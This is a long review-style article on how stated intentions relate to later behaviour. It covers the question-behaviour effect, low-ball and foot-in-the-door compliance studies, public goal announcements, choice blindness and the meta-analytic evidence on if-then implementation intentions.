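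Intentions also predict behaviour modestly better when people feel they have more control over the action. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Behavioral Control Moderating Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, pooled 39 sets of health data covering 13,121 people. Among people with average perceived control, those whose intentions were one standard deviation stronger scored 0.489 standard deviations higher on behaviour. The figure was 0.555 when perceived control was one standard deviation above average and 0.423 when it was one below. All the data came from two research groups, and the difference disappeared in studies where most people gave high ratings for intention or control. The questionnaires also measured only perceived control, which can differ from actual control. For example, a voter who is wrong about when the polling station closes may feel fully in control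 and still arrive too late.

In newer data on habit, Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues found almost no difference in how well intentions predict behaviours that easily become habits and those that don't. The estimate for intention was 0.298 for the first group and 0.308 for the second. It was highest for drinking alcohol, at 0.460, although drinking can easily become habitual. Earlier meta-analyses had compared things people do often in the same setting, such as attending class, with rarer ones such as giving blood. Their results supported a common theory that habit weakens the link between intention and action, because someone with a strong habit responds to a familiar place or time without consulting her intentions.

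Hagger and colleagues suspect that their categories were too coarse, because any study of a habitual behaviour also includes people who haven't formed the habit. According to Sheeran and Webb, some experience of a behaviour makes intentions more stable and so more predictive, but after a great deal of experience, habit guides the behaviour instead.

The same habit meta-analysis found that intentions predicted behaviour about equally well over delays of up to four weeks (0.337) and longer ones (0.323), even though a longer delay gives people more time to change their minds or forget. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, however, changes in intention had less effect on behaviour when researchers measured it more than 11.5 weeks later. The results may differ because a four-week dividing line is too early to show the decline, or because a newly strengthened intention fades faster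 than one a person has held for years.

People can also forget their intentions within seconds. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment on prospective memory (remembering to carry out an intention at the right time). After a five-second delay, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they had intended, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. In another study, which Prestwich and colleagues cite, 70% of people who had intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer but hadn't done so said that they forgot. That figure is less certain because forgetting is a convenient excuse and people often misjudge why they acted as they did. If forgetting is common, though, increasing people's motivation won't be enough, and they may need a reminder or an if-then plan tied to a particular moment.

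### Forecasts by other people

In everyday life the alternative to trusting someone's "I will" is often to ask somebody else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, started from the finding that people typically think they are more likely than their peers to behave generously. Most people can't be more generous than most of their peers, so either they overrate themselves or they underrate everyone else. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, summarises the tests that he and his co-workers ran:

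| Action | Forecast about oneself | Forecast about others | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

Students overestimated themselves by 23 to 40 points. Their forecasts about others were much more accurate but still too high in every row, so the students weren't cynical about each other.

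Forecasts can be too high on average and still separate the people who will act from those who won't. If everyone exaggerated their chance of voting by the same amount, the people most likely to vote would still give the highest numbers. In one voting study, people's own forecasts predicted whether they voted only slightly better than forecasts by other students did (correlations of 0.51 and 0.48), even though people know their own circumstances and the other students knew just five facts about each person's view of the election. A stated intention can therefore be informative without adding much to what a moderately well-informed stranger could guess.

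Dunning's explanation is that people give their own intentions too much weight and their circumstances too little. He and Emily Balcetis asked students to imagine a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. The students thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. For other people, they predicted 72% alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students' forecasts for others were far too high but nearly right about the size of the drop, while for themselves they predicted no drop.

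The same mistake can lead people to turn down help. In another study, people expected a service that offered savings tips and monitored their spending to make almost no difference to whether they met their budget goals, because they thought success depended on how strongly they intended to save. But people randomly assigned to the service were about 11% more likely to meet their goals.

Past results can help correct people's predictions about themselves. *Others' predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, a forum post, describes an experiment by Erik Helzer and Dunning in which Cornell students predicted their next exam grades. An anonymous student also predicted each person's grade, knowing only an earlier score. Dunning reports that people relied too heavily on the grade they were aiming for when predicting their own results, but relied, appropriately, on past achievement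 when predicting other people's. A stated intention may still predict better than past results when the action is mostly within the person's control, such as buying a daffodil, since getting a good grade takes more than wanting one.

People also differ in how much they overestimate themselves. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found that people from cultures that emphasise the group generally predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist ones. In one of the comparisons Dunning describes, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to give some. Children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from countries such as Spain gave, on average, as many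 as they had predicted.

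## Does stating an intention change what people do next?

Asking people to predict how well they will behave may make them behave better, even if they overestimate themselves. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes a 1980 study in which the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When the real request came later, 31% of this group agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. The group's predictions were 18 percentage points too high, but they would have been 45 points too high if making them had not changed what people did. Making the prediction therefore removed more than half of the error, and Sherman called such errors "self-erasing".

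Predicting also made people less likely to do something undesirable. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that 40% of those who had made a prediction did it, compared with 68% of those who hadn't.

Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect. As in the invented voting example, they measure it by choosing at random whom to ask, so the result includes the effect of merely hearing the question. This is the most common kind of experiment on stated intentions.

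### Asking people whether they will vote

On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, Greenwald and his co-workers phoned 60 registered students at Ohio State University. The callers checked that each student knew where and when to vote, then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to ask if the student expected to vote. All 32 students who were asked said yes. If students who claimed to have voted elsewhere are counted as voters, 87.5% of those 32 voted, compared with 64.3% of the other 28.

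All 32 students who were asked said they would vote, so the 23-point difference is the effect on people who said yes. The answers didn't help predict which of them would vote, because the four who didn't had given the same answer as the 28 who did. The callers also asked for each student's most important reason for voting, so giving a reason may have produced part of the effect.

With so few students, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 44 points. The same team had tested the question on 62 students who hadn't yet registered to vote. Of those who made a prediction, 41% registered, compared with 33% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

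Later experiments found that asking people to predict whether they would vote had little or no effect on turnout. Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the study with a larger group that was more like the American electorate and found no evidence of the effect. In the 2008 presidential election, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) found that asking for a prediction raised turnout only marginally, whereas helping people make a concrete plan raised it more. Wilding and colleagues pooled eight tests on voting and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

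### The pooled experiments

Several teams have combined experiments on many kinds of behaviour. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) gives the highest estimate of the effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) included only published tests. The lowest estimate comes from a review of randomised health trials, which Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) defend as their own work in a commentary on Wood's paper with the same title.

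| Review | What it pooled | Average effect (d) | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies, published and unpublished | 0.28 | not given |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests, including questions about past behaviour | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised studies of health behaviour | 0.09 | not given |

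The corrections are needed because small studies with unimpressive results often go unpublished. Reviewers check whether the small studies they can find lean towards large effects, estimate how many small studies with weaker effects are missing, and add stand-ins for them. Wood's team added 18 stand-ins and Wilding's team added 20. In the 27 tests that Wilding and colleagues judged to have a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.07. If half of a group would have acted anyway, an effect of 0.24 raises the share who act to about 61%, while 0.07 raises it to about 53%.

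A comparison in Wilding's review shows how easily predictive value can be mistaken for a binding effect. Seven studies sent questionnaires to people chosen at random and analysed the results in two ways. The effect was 0.42 among people who filled in the questionnaire, but 0.08 among everyone who received one. People who return a questionnaire about giving blood are probably keener on giving blood to begin with, so leaving out the rest undoes the random choice. The lower figure also has a weakness, because it includes people who never answered and so stated no intention.

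The reviews differ on whether stating an intention works as well as making a prediction. In Wood's data, prediction questions, such as "Do you predict that you will?", had an effect of 0.29. Intention questions had an effect of 0.12, which wasn't reliably different from zero, but there were only 15 tests of them, and the gap could have been due to chance. Wilding and colleagues found almost no gap, with effects of 0.25 for prediction questions and 0.23 for questions about intentions alone.

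Questions had more effect on easy and socially approved actions, and on students in laboratories. For risky or undesirable behaviour, Wood and colleagues found a negligible average effect of −0.05, but individual studies found effects in both directions. Some questions about illegal drug use were followed by more drug use.

Wood's team thought the technique could be very valuable for public health. Rodrigues and colleagues disagree, citing two large recent trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, that found no effect. They also ask whether a questionnaire does any more than a simple reminder. If it doesn't, people's answers may not affect the result.

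### Saying yes before knowing the cost

Car dealers are said to offer a customer a very good price, wait for her to decide to buy, and then raise the price, saying they had found a mistake. Psychologists call this low-balling. In *Low-ball procedure for producing compliance*, Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues (1978) phoned students to recruit them for an experiment that started at seven in the morning. They told some students the time before asking them to take part. They told the others only after they had said yes, and those students could still refuse.

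| | Agreed to come at 7 a.m. | Turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the time first | 31% | 24% |
| Said yes first | 56% | 53% |

Every student who agreed to come knew about the early start before giving a final answer, so the groups differed only in whether they had already agreed to a more attractive request. That earlier agreement more than doubled attendance. Of the students who made it and then accepted the early start, almost all showed up.

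Burger and Cornelius (2003), in *Raising the price of agreement*, tested whether saying yes to an attractive first offer mattered, or just hearing the offer. Their caller asked students for five dollars towards a scholarship fund and offered a coupon for a free smoothie. In one group, she waited for the student to agree, then said the coupons had run out and asked whether the student would still give; 78% of the group agreed. In a second group, she interrupted herself with the same news before the student could reply, and 16% agreed. In a third group, which never heard of any coupon, 42% agreed.

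In the second group, losing a coupon put people off when they hadn't yet agreed to anything. When the loss came a few seconds later, after people had said yes, the rate was the highest of the three. This is about as close as any experiment comes to isolating the effect of the statement itself, and that effect is far larger than any in the reviews of the question-behaviour effect. But the students were still on the phone to the person they had just said yes to. A voter who answers a canvasser on Monday has until Thursday to forget, and the canvasser won't be at the polling station.

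It seems to matter who makes the request. In *The low-ball compliance technique*, Burger and Petty (1981) had a different person make the second, more demanding request, and having agreed to the first no longer made students more likely to comply. The students may have felt more obligated to the first caller than committed to the task.

### Starting with a small favour

The foot-in-the-door technique also starts by getting people to agree, but to a separate, smaller request. In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) phoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked whether a team of five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who got only the second call.

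In a more relevant group, women agreed to answer the questions, but the caller thanked them and said he was only lining up respondents. Later, 33% of them agreed to the visit. That is well below the rate among women who had answered the questions, and 11 points above the rate among women who had no first call, a difference that could be due to chance with 36 women in each group. So doing a small favour had a clear effect, and merely agreeing to do one may have had little. These women had also agreed only to answer questions about soap and had stated no intention about letting strangers into their kitchens.

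In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Only 17% agreed if nobody had visited them before. Among people who had earlier accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Nearly half of those who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed, even though the petition had nothing to do with driving and a different person had brought it. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do one good turn start to see themselves as the kind of person who does good turns.

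Few later studies found an effect that large. Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) pooled the research in *Fifteen years of foot-in-the-door research* and concluded that the effect was real but weak. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

### Telling other people

People are often advised to announce a goal so that others will hold them to it. In *Commitment and voluntary energy conservation*, Pallak and Cummings (1976) asked homeowners in Iowa to commit to using less energy. They told some that their names would be published and promised others anonymity. The households that expected publicity held down their gas and electricity use better than the anonymous ones. The anonymous households did no better than those that had made no commitment, so a private commitment seems to have had no binding effect in this case.

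*When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who wanted to become something, such as a lawyer or a psychologist, did less to act on their intentions when other people took notice of those intentions. An aspiring lawyer can feel closer to her goal by studying, buying the right books, or having other people see her as a future lawyer. If an audience takes note of her intention to read law journals, she may already feel a little more like a lawyer and so have less need to read them.

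In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down their two most important study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter read what half of the students had written, supposedly to check that they had understood the instructions. She told the other students that the page was there by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, the students whose intentions nobody had read reported acting on them on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for the others.

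The second experiment measured how long people worked instead of relying on self-reports. Law students rated how strongly they intended to make the best use of educational opportunities. The experimenter either looked at the answer and checked it with them or let them drop the form into a box unseen. They could then spend up to about 45 minutes solving legal cases. Students whose answers the experimenter had checked worked for 41.5 minutes, and the others worked for 45.7.

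In the third study, psychology students said that they intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions, and then had the chance to watch a 40-minute one. Among those who wanted to be clinical psychologists, the most committed watched for 28 minutes if the experimenter had read their intention and 39 if she hadn't. The less committed watched for about 31 minutes either way. Whether she had read it also made no difference to students who didn't want to be clinical psychologists.

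These differences are large, but the last comparison rests on 13 people. In a study that small, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so the published figure is likely to be too high. No large direct replication appears to have been published. Glessmer (2025), who writes about teaching, expected to find later research on the paper's question of how the wording of an intention matters, but instead came across a study of people displaying their identities on Instagram.

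Every student in Gollwitzer and colleagues' experiments stated an intention, and the researchers varied only whether somebody took notice of it. Students who had stated nothing might have worked less than either group, so the experiments don't show that announcing a goal makes people less likely to reach it, as popular accounts tend to say. Nobody suggested to the students that the experimenter would check up on them afterwards. Gollwitzer and colleagues propose that the drop in work after an intention is noticed might disappear if the audience had some power, or if the intention were specific enough for others to see whether it had been kept.

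One experiment in *When goals are known*, by Klein, Lount and colleagues (2020), gives some support to the first suggestion. Students set themselves a target for a dull computer task. Some told it to a lab assistant in a suit, whom the researchers introduced as a doctoral student in business. Others told it to the same assistant in casual clothes, introduced as a student at the local community college. Students who told the supposed doctoral student did better than those who told nobody, while telling the supposed community college student made no difference. The students seem to have cared what the doctoral student would think of them, which would explain why having someone glance indifferently at a questionnaire doesn't have the same effect.

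### Defending a choice one never made

In all of these experiments, people had actually said or done the thing that later influenced them. The shopper who wrongly praised the knit of her tights, for example, had picked that pair herself. Choice blindness experiments instead give people a false record of what they chose.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and on some trials asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of the trials, he had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used sleight of hand to give the participant the face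 they had turned down.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including cases where they later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Their explanations for choices they hadn't made were about as fluent and confident as those for their real choices. Some praised details that appeared only in the face they had rejected, such as earrings, so they can't have been reporting why they made the original choice.

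The same group then tested whether people later act consistently with such explanations. In *Choice blindness and preference change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) had participants choose from the same pairs a second time. People who had accepted a swapped photograph were much more likely than usual to switch to the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it more highly.

In ordinary studies of whether choosing changes preferences, a person who picks one of two prints and later rates it more highly may have liked it better all along, with the first rating too rough to show it. This design rules out that explanation because the experimenter presents the face a participant liked less as the one she chose. However, people who miss a swap may be those who hardly preferred either face, and they might have changed their minds anyway.

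In *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), participants filled in a survey on political issues, and the researchers secretly moved some answers to the opposite side. They asked one group only to confirm the altered answers and another group to give arguments for them as well. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Both groups then shifted towards the positions they had wrongly accepted, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger in the group that had given arguments. Since both groups had seen false answers, the extra shift came from giving those arguments. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

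A statement can therefore have a binding effect with no earlier intention behind it. (Researchers can do something similar to a language model by editing the text it has already written.) But these experiments mostly measured ratings and choices without real consequences. The closest to a study of intentions about real conduct is *How the polls can be both spot on and dead wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), conducted before a Swedish general election. The researchers altered voters' answers to a policy survey to favour the opposing coalition, then asked the voters to explain the altered answers. Afterwards, 10% of participants said they would now vote for the other side and another 19% had become undecided, but nobody knows how they voted.

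### What the explanations predict

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for consistency pressure. They agree that people will often do what they have said, but they differ about when.

| Explanation | Why the statement would matter | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | People work out what they want from what they have said and done, much as an observer would | A false record of a choice should work like a real one |
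| Dissonance | It is uncomfortable to fall short of one's word or one's standards | The effect should shrink when something else relieves or excuses the discomfort |
| Accountability | Other people can check, and may think less of the speaker | The effect should depend on who is listening |
| Easier recall | The question brings an existing attitude to mind | People who dislike the action should do it less, and the effect should fade |

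Easier recall explains one result that the other explanations can't. Spangenberg and colleagues describe a study that asked people whether they intended to buy a chocolate bar, without naming any brand. People then more often chose brands they already liked and less often chose brands they disliked. They hadn't said anything about a brand, so they had no statement to be consistent with. *Why does asking questions change health behaviours?* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2013) provides direct evidence from 151 university staff and students. Researchers asked some of them about their intentions to eat healthily, then timed how quickly participants could give their attitudes and secretly recorded what they ate from a selection of snacks. The questions made attitudes quicker to come to mind, and this accounted for at least part of the effect on eating.

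But recall can't be the full explanation. Its effect should wear off in hours or days, whereas one team found that questions about giving blood still affected donations a year later. Recall also can't explain why asking people about a new brand of ice cream made them more likely to choose it, since nobody had an attitude to it yet. Nor can it explain why people in choice blindness experiments move away from the attitude they started with.

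Accountability fits the Iowa households and low-balling, which stopped working when a new person made the second request. The evidence from simple questions is inconsistent. Wood's review found about the same effect whether or not the researcher had personal contact with participants (0.22 and 0.24). Wilding's found a larger effect face to face than by post (0.23 and 0.06). Spangenberg's found that face-to-face interviews made people less likely to act, though from only five studies, three of them in the same article. Accountability also doesn't explain why petition signers later accepted an ugly sign from a stranger.

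Dissonance has had the most attention. Wilding and colleagues describe a test in which members of their team sent people questionnaires about bowel cancer screening. Paying people to fill in a questionnaire gives them a reason for having said good things about screening, so they should feel less pressure to live up to what they said. As predicted, 97.8% returned the screening kit after an unpaid questionnaire, compared with 94.3% when it came with an offer of £5 and 94.5% after a questionnaire on something else. If payment only encouraged people to answer, as the recall explanation assumes, it shouldn't have removed the effect. Yet across the studies in Wood's review, the effect was larger when researchers paid participants (0.36) than when they didn't (0.19). Paid studies probably differ in other ways, for instance by using more students, but the pattern is some evidence against dissonance.

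Other results are split too. In one study, letting people reassure themselves about their own worth, which is known to relieve dissonance, weakened the question-behaviour effect. In another, people who said they cared a lot about being consistent were no more affected by a question than anyone else. For each study they reviewed, Wood and colleagues had judges rate how uncomfortable people would feel about breaking their word, but the ratings didn't predict the size of the effect. Spangenberg and colleagues checked predictions from each theory against their data. Explanations based on consistency did best, with seven of twelve predictions confirmed, compared with two of eight for explanations based on attitudes. They call the score a rough indicator, and several of the confirmed predictions would support a rival theory equally well.

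The main result of the classic test of dissonance theory has since failed to replicate. In that test, people write an essay against their own views, and the theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will change their views more than those who don't. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, ran the test in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants, and freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. People who wrote against their own views did still move towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral.

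Self-perception explains that result better, because reading one's own essay could suggest a new view to the writer, although the usual form of the theory also predicts that people will discount what they felt forced to write. It is the most natural explanation of choice blindness, where people notice no conflict that could make them uncomfortable and have no audience to satisfy except an experimenter who would accept either face. But a changed view of oneself doesn't always lead to more effort. In a fourth experiment by Gollwitzer and colleagues, 24 law students wrote down their career intentions, then either read them out to the group or rated pictures of landscapes. Those who had read them out said they felt more like jurists. The comparison is imperfect, since a few minutes of talking about law might make anyone feel more like a lawyer than looking at landscapes does. If the finding is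 right, though, someone who hears herself announce a goal may conclude either that she is the kind of person who will do the work or that she has already nearly reached the goal.

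## Why do if-then plans help, and how much?

Announcing a goal leaves open when the speaker will do anything about it. A law student can tell her friends every evening that she means to read more law journals, and never find a good moment to open one. In 1993 Peter Gollwitzer, who later ran the experiments on announced goals, proposed that people could add a second sentence that names such a moment and says what they will do in it. He called it an implementation intention, and many psychologists simply call it an if-then plan. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, give an example that runs roughly like this:

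- Goal intention: "I intend to get an A in introductory psychology."
- Implementation intention: "If I'm going to bed on a Sunday night, then I'll set my alarm early and read the textbook before the lecture."

The goal intention names a result. The implementation intention picks out a situation, which psychologists call the cue, and ties an action to it.

In most experiments, all participants adopt the goal, and the researchers ask a randomly chosen group to also make an if-then plan. The difference between the groups therefore measures how much the plan binds the later actions of people who already intend to reach the goal.

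### From noticing to acting

A student who has only the goal can fail in several ways on Sunday night. She may not think of the goal, or may not see bedtime as a chance to act on it. Even if she does, she still has to decide what to do and get over her reluctance to wake up early.

According to Gollwitzer's theory, the student's plan helps in two steps. Choosing the cue in advance makes it more active in her memory, so she notices it more easily when it arrives. Linking the action to the cue then lets the cue start the action without a fresh decision. Gollwitzer calls this "strategic automaticity" because the student decides deliberately once and afterwards acts much as she would from habit. Velleman's man in the armchair gets up because he would dislike having said something false, but the student's plan could work even if she doesn't mind that.

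*If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) traces the idea to an old dispute between the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Narziss Ach. Lewin thought an intention works like a need, while Ach thought it is only an association between a situation and a response. Neither view prevailed, and Gollwitzer suggested that there might be two types of intention, so both views could be right.

In an experiment that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe, Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Midden tested the first step. They asked people to redeem a coupon while walking through a cafeteria to the exit, and told them what they would see on the way. Half of the participants turned this information into an if-then plan. Before setting off, everyone had to judge quickly whether strings of letters were words. The planners were faster to recognise words related to the cue, and more of them redeemed the coupon.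 Their faster recognition statistically accounted for the link between planning and redeeming.

Webb and Sheeran tested both steps together. They told participants to look out for a made-up word, "avenda", in a word-search puzzle. Some only familiarised themselves with the word so they could respond quickly, while others made a plan to respond quickly when they saw it. Before the puzzle, the researchers measured how readily the word came to mind and how strongly participants associated it with the response. Each measure separately explained part of the planners' advantage.

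Mediation is weaker evidence than the experiments' main results because the researchers randomly assigned people to make a plan but didn't control how easily the cue came to mind. Planning might also make people take the whole task more seriously, which would speed up both their recognition and their actions.

Other experiments make that explanation less likely, because the benefit was specific to the planned cue. In one, participants had to press a button whenever a number appeared, and some also planned to press it especially fast for the number 3. Those with the plan responded faster to the 3 than people with only the goal did, whether a simultaneous second task was easy or hard. In another, participants sorted shapes into round and angular ones, and some planned to respond fast to triangles. After a triangle flashed up too briefly to be seen consciously, these participants classified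 angular shapes faster, but people with only the goal did not. Pressing a button takes a fraction of a second, though, so these results may not extend to longer actions such as a five-kilometre run.

If-then plans seem to help people start acting more efficiently, rather than making them want the goal more. *The Best Laid Plans* describes the effect this way, and the results for weak goals support it. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer found that a plan greatly helped participants who were strongly committed to the goal but didn't help those who weren't. If plans worked by increasing motivation, people with little of it should have benefited most. *How to maximize implementation intention effects* reports that plans also help less when people doubt that they can reach the goal.

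### How large is the average effect?

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on reaching goals. If half of a group would reach a goal without an if-then plan, an effect of that size raises the share to about 76%. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer call this effect "quite astounding" because the comparison groups usually had the same goal.

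Some individual studies found even larger effects. In a study of breast self-examination, 64% of the women who had made a plan examined themselves, compared with 14% of the others. Plans also helped people act on brief opportunities. In one study with limited time to act, 70% of those with a plan acted in time, compared with 33% of those with only a goal.

*Implementation Intentions* (Yu-kai Chou, 2026), a guide for product designers, describes a study that is harder to interpret. Students completed 62% of their difficult personal projects when they had made a plan and 22% when they hadn't. For easy projects, the figures were 84% and 78%. But the students chose whether to plan, so those who planned may have cared more about their projects. The 40-point gap for difficult projects shows that having a plan predicts completion, but the binding effect of the plan itself could be much smaller.

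The average also fell as evidence accumulated. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, which first appeared online in 2024, pooled 642 tests. The average effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on whether researchers had measured thinking, feeling or behaviour. Behaviour had the lowest figure. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, an online glossary entry, gives the overall results, and Chou gives the same ones together with the comparisons between types of plan:

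| Results from the 642 tests | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.36 |
| Behaviour only (301 tests) | 0.27 |
| All outcomes, after adding stand-ins for missing studies | 0.35 |
| All outcomes, after a stricter correction for publication bias | 0.15 |
| Plans in if-then form | 0.43 |
| Plans in the form of a schedule | 0.29 |
| Plans that people rehearsed | 0.45 |
| Plans that people did not rehearse | 0.33 |

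The two corrections for publication bias give very different estimates. Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2023) developed the stricter one, which fits 12 statistical models to the same results and averages their estimates. Some of the models allow for unpublished failures. The 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 0.22, well below the uncorrected average.

The Replication Index blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this method overcorrects. The method's initial assumptions about how large effects tend to be can pull an estimate towards zero, and the weight it gives to a model with no effect can pull the estimate further. The second pull can't matter much here, because the no-effect model would have received almost no weight. According to Chou, the same analysis found extreme evidence that the effect of planning is real. The true average probably lies between 0.15 and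 0.36.

The average effect of if-then plans on behaviour may be smaller than the reported 0.27. If publication bias inflated the behavioural results by the same proportion as the other results, the average would be about 0.11. An effect of 0.27 raises the share of people who act from 50% to about 62%, while an effect of 0.11 raises it to about 55%.

Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when plans had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated. These are mostly comparisons between different studies, which may have differed in other ways too. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, raise this problem for the wording of plans. Sheeran and colleagues could count a plan as if-then only if they could find out what it said. The wording is easy to find out in a laboratory, where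 researchers usually give everyone the same sentence, but hard in a health trial where hundreds of people write their own. Part of the difference between 0.43 and 0.29 may therefore come from comparing laboratory studies with studies of everyday life.

There is better evidence that motivation matters, since its influence also appears within a single kind of behaviour. The online magazine Silicon Canals reports a meta-analysis of exercise studies in which plans had an effect of around zero for groups with little intention to exercise and a small to medium effect for groups with strong intentions.

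Two newer reviews also found modest benefits. Melum and Martiny-Huenger included only trials in which people made true if-then plans and the comparison group got the same encouragement to eat fruit and vegetables. Across 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, the planners ate 0.29 more portions per day, or roughly 23 grams. Every trial relied on people's own reports of what they ate.

*The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) pooled 42 studies with almost 13,000 children and found an average effect of 0.31. The average fell to 0.18 without studies that had extreme results, one of which had reported an effect of 2.85. As with the 642 tests, corrections for publication bias gave different estimates, one 0.15 and another 0.38. Only two of the 52 results had a low risk of bias. The plans helped younger children more, perhaps because they have more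 trouble regulating themselves.

### Trials outside the laboratory

In large field trials, researchers often can't make sure that people form a plan. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, Nickerson and Rogers had callers ask registered Democrats whether they intended to vote, and then what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Official records for 287,228 people showed that 43.8% of those on the list for these calls voted, compared with 42.9% of those nobody called.

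People often quote a larger figure from this trial, 4.1 percentage points. As The Behavioral Scientist explains, that is the estimated effect on the people the callers reached. The researchers calculated it by assuming that the calls had no effect on anyone else. The effect across the whole list was 0.9 points, so the callers must have reached about 22% of the list. On the scale used in the meta-analyses, the effect is about 0.02 for the whole list and 0.09 for the people reached.

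A completed call raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points among people who were the only eligible voter in their household, but had no significant effect in households with several voters. Perhaps people who live with other voters already talk about when they will go to the polling station, so the caller's questions added nothing new.

In a trial on flu vaccination, Katherine Milkman and her co-workers (2011) prompted people to plan when they would get their injection. People who received the more specific prompt had a higher vaccination rate, but only at sites that offered vaccination on a single day.

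Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, tested planning for a repeated activity. They randomly assigned 877 members of a private gym either to choose the days and times they would come over the next two weeks or to write down the days they had exercised in the previous two. Planning did not increase attendance, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a sizeable benefit. The members had taken the planning seriously and most believed that planning helps, so people's impression that a plan is useful is poor evidence that it is.

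The comparison group may also have exercised slightly more than it otherwise would have, because questions about past behaviour can affect what people do next. But this question-behaviour effect is so small that it could hardly have hidden a large benefit from planning.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is whom the researchers count. Laboratory participants who are told to make a plan almost always make one, but nearly four-fifths of the people on the voting trial's list never spoke to a caller, which pulled the average down. The 4.1-point estimate for people who did speak to a caller is the better measure of what plans do, but campaigners deciding whether the calls are worth the money need the 0.9-point average for the whole list, because they will pay for unanswered calls too.

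People who take part in small studies may also be unusually willing. In a study by Sheeran and Orbell, 114 women at one rural English medical practice returned questionnaires about cervical screening. Some of the questionnaires also asked the women to plan how they would book the appointment, including when and where. According to medical records, 92% of the planners attended, compared with 69% of the rest, an effect size of about 0.9. But only half of the women sent a questionnaire returned it, and those who did were already highly motivated, so they were the group that plans should help most.

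Studies also differ in how they measure results. The screening study and the voting trial used records, whereas many other studies ask people what they did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning for health in which effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured behaviour and from 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported behaviour. Consistency pressure may inflate the self-reports here too.

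None of this explains why Carrera and colleagues found no benefit for the gym members who made plans. The form of the plans may have mattered. Melum and Martiny-Huenger say that "going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" isn't strictly an if-then plan, since there may be nothing to notice at that time unless the person looks at a clock. Going for a run also takes some preparation, which people can forget. In the laboratory, the triangle or the number 3 is bound to appear on the screen, and the participant's finger is already on the button.

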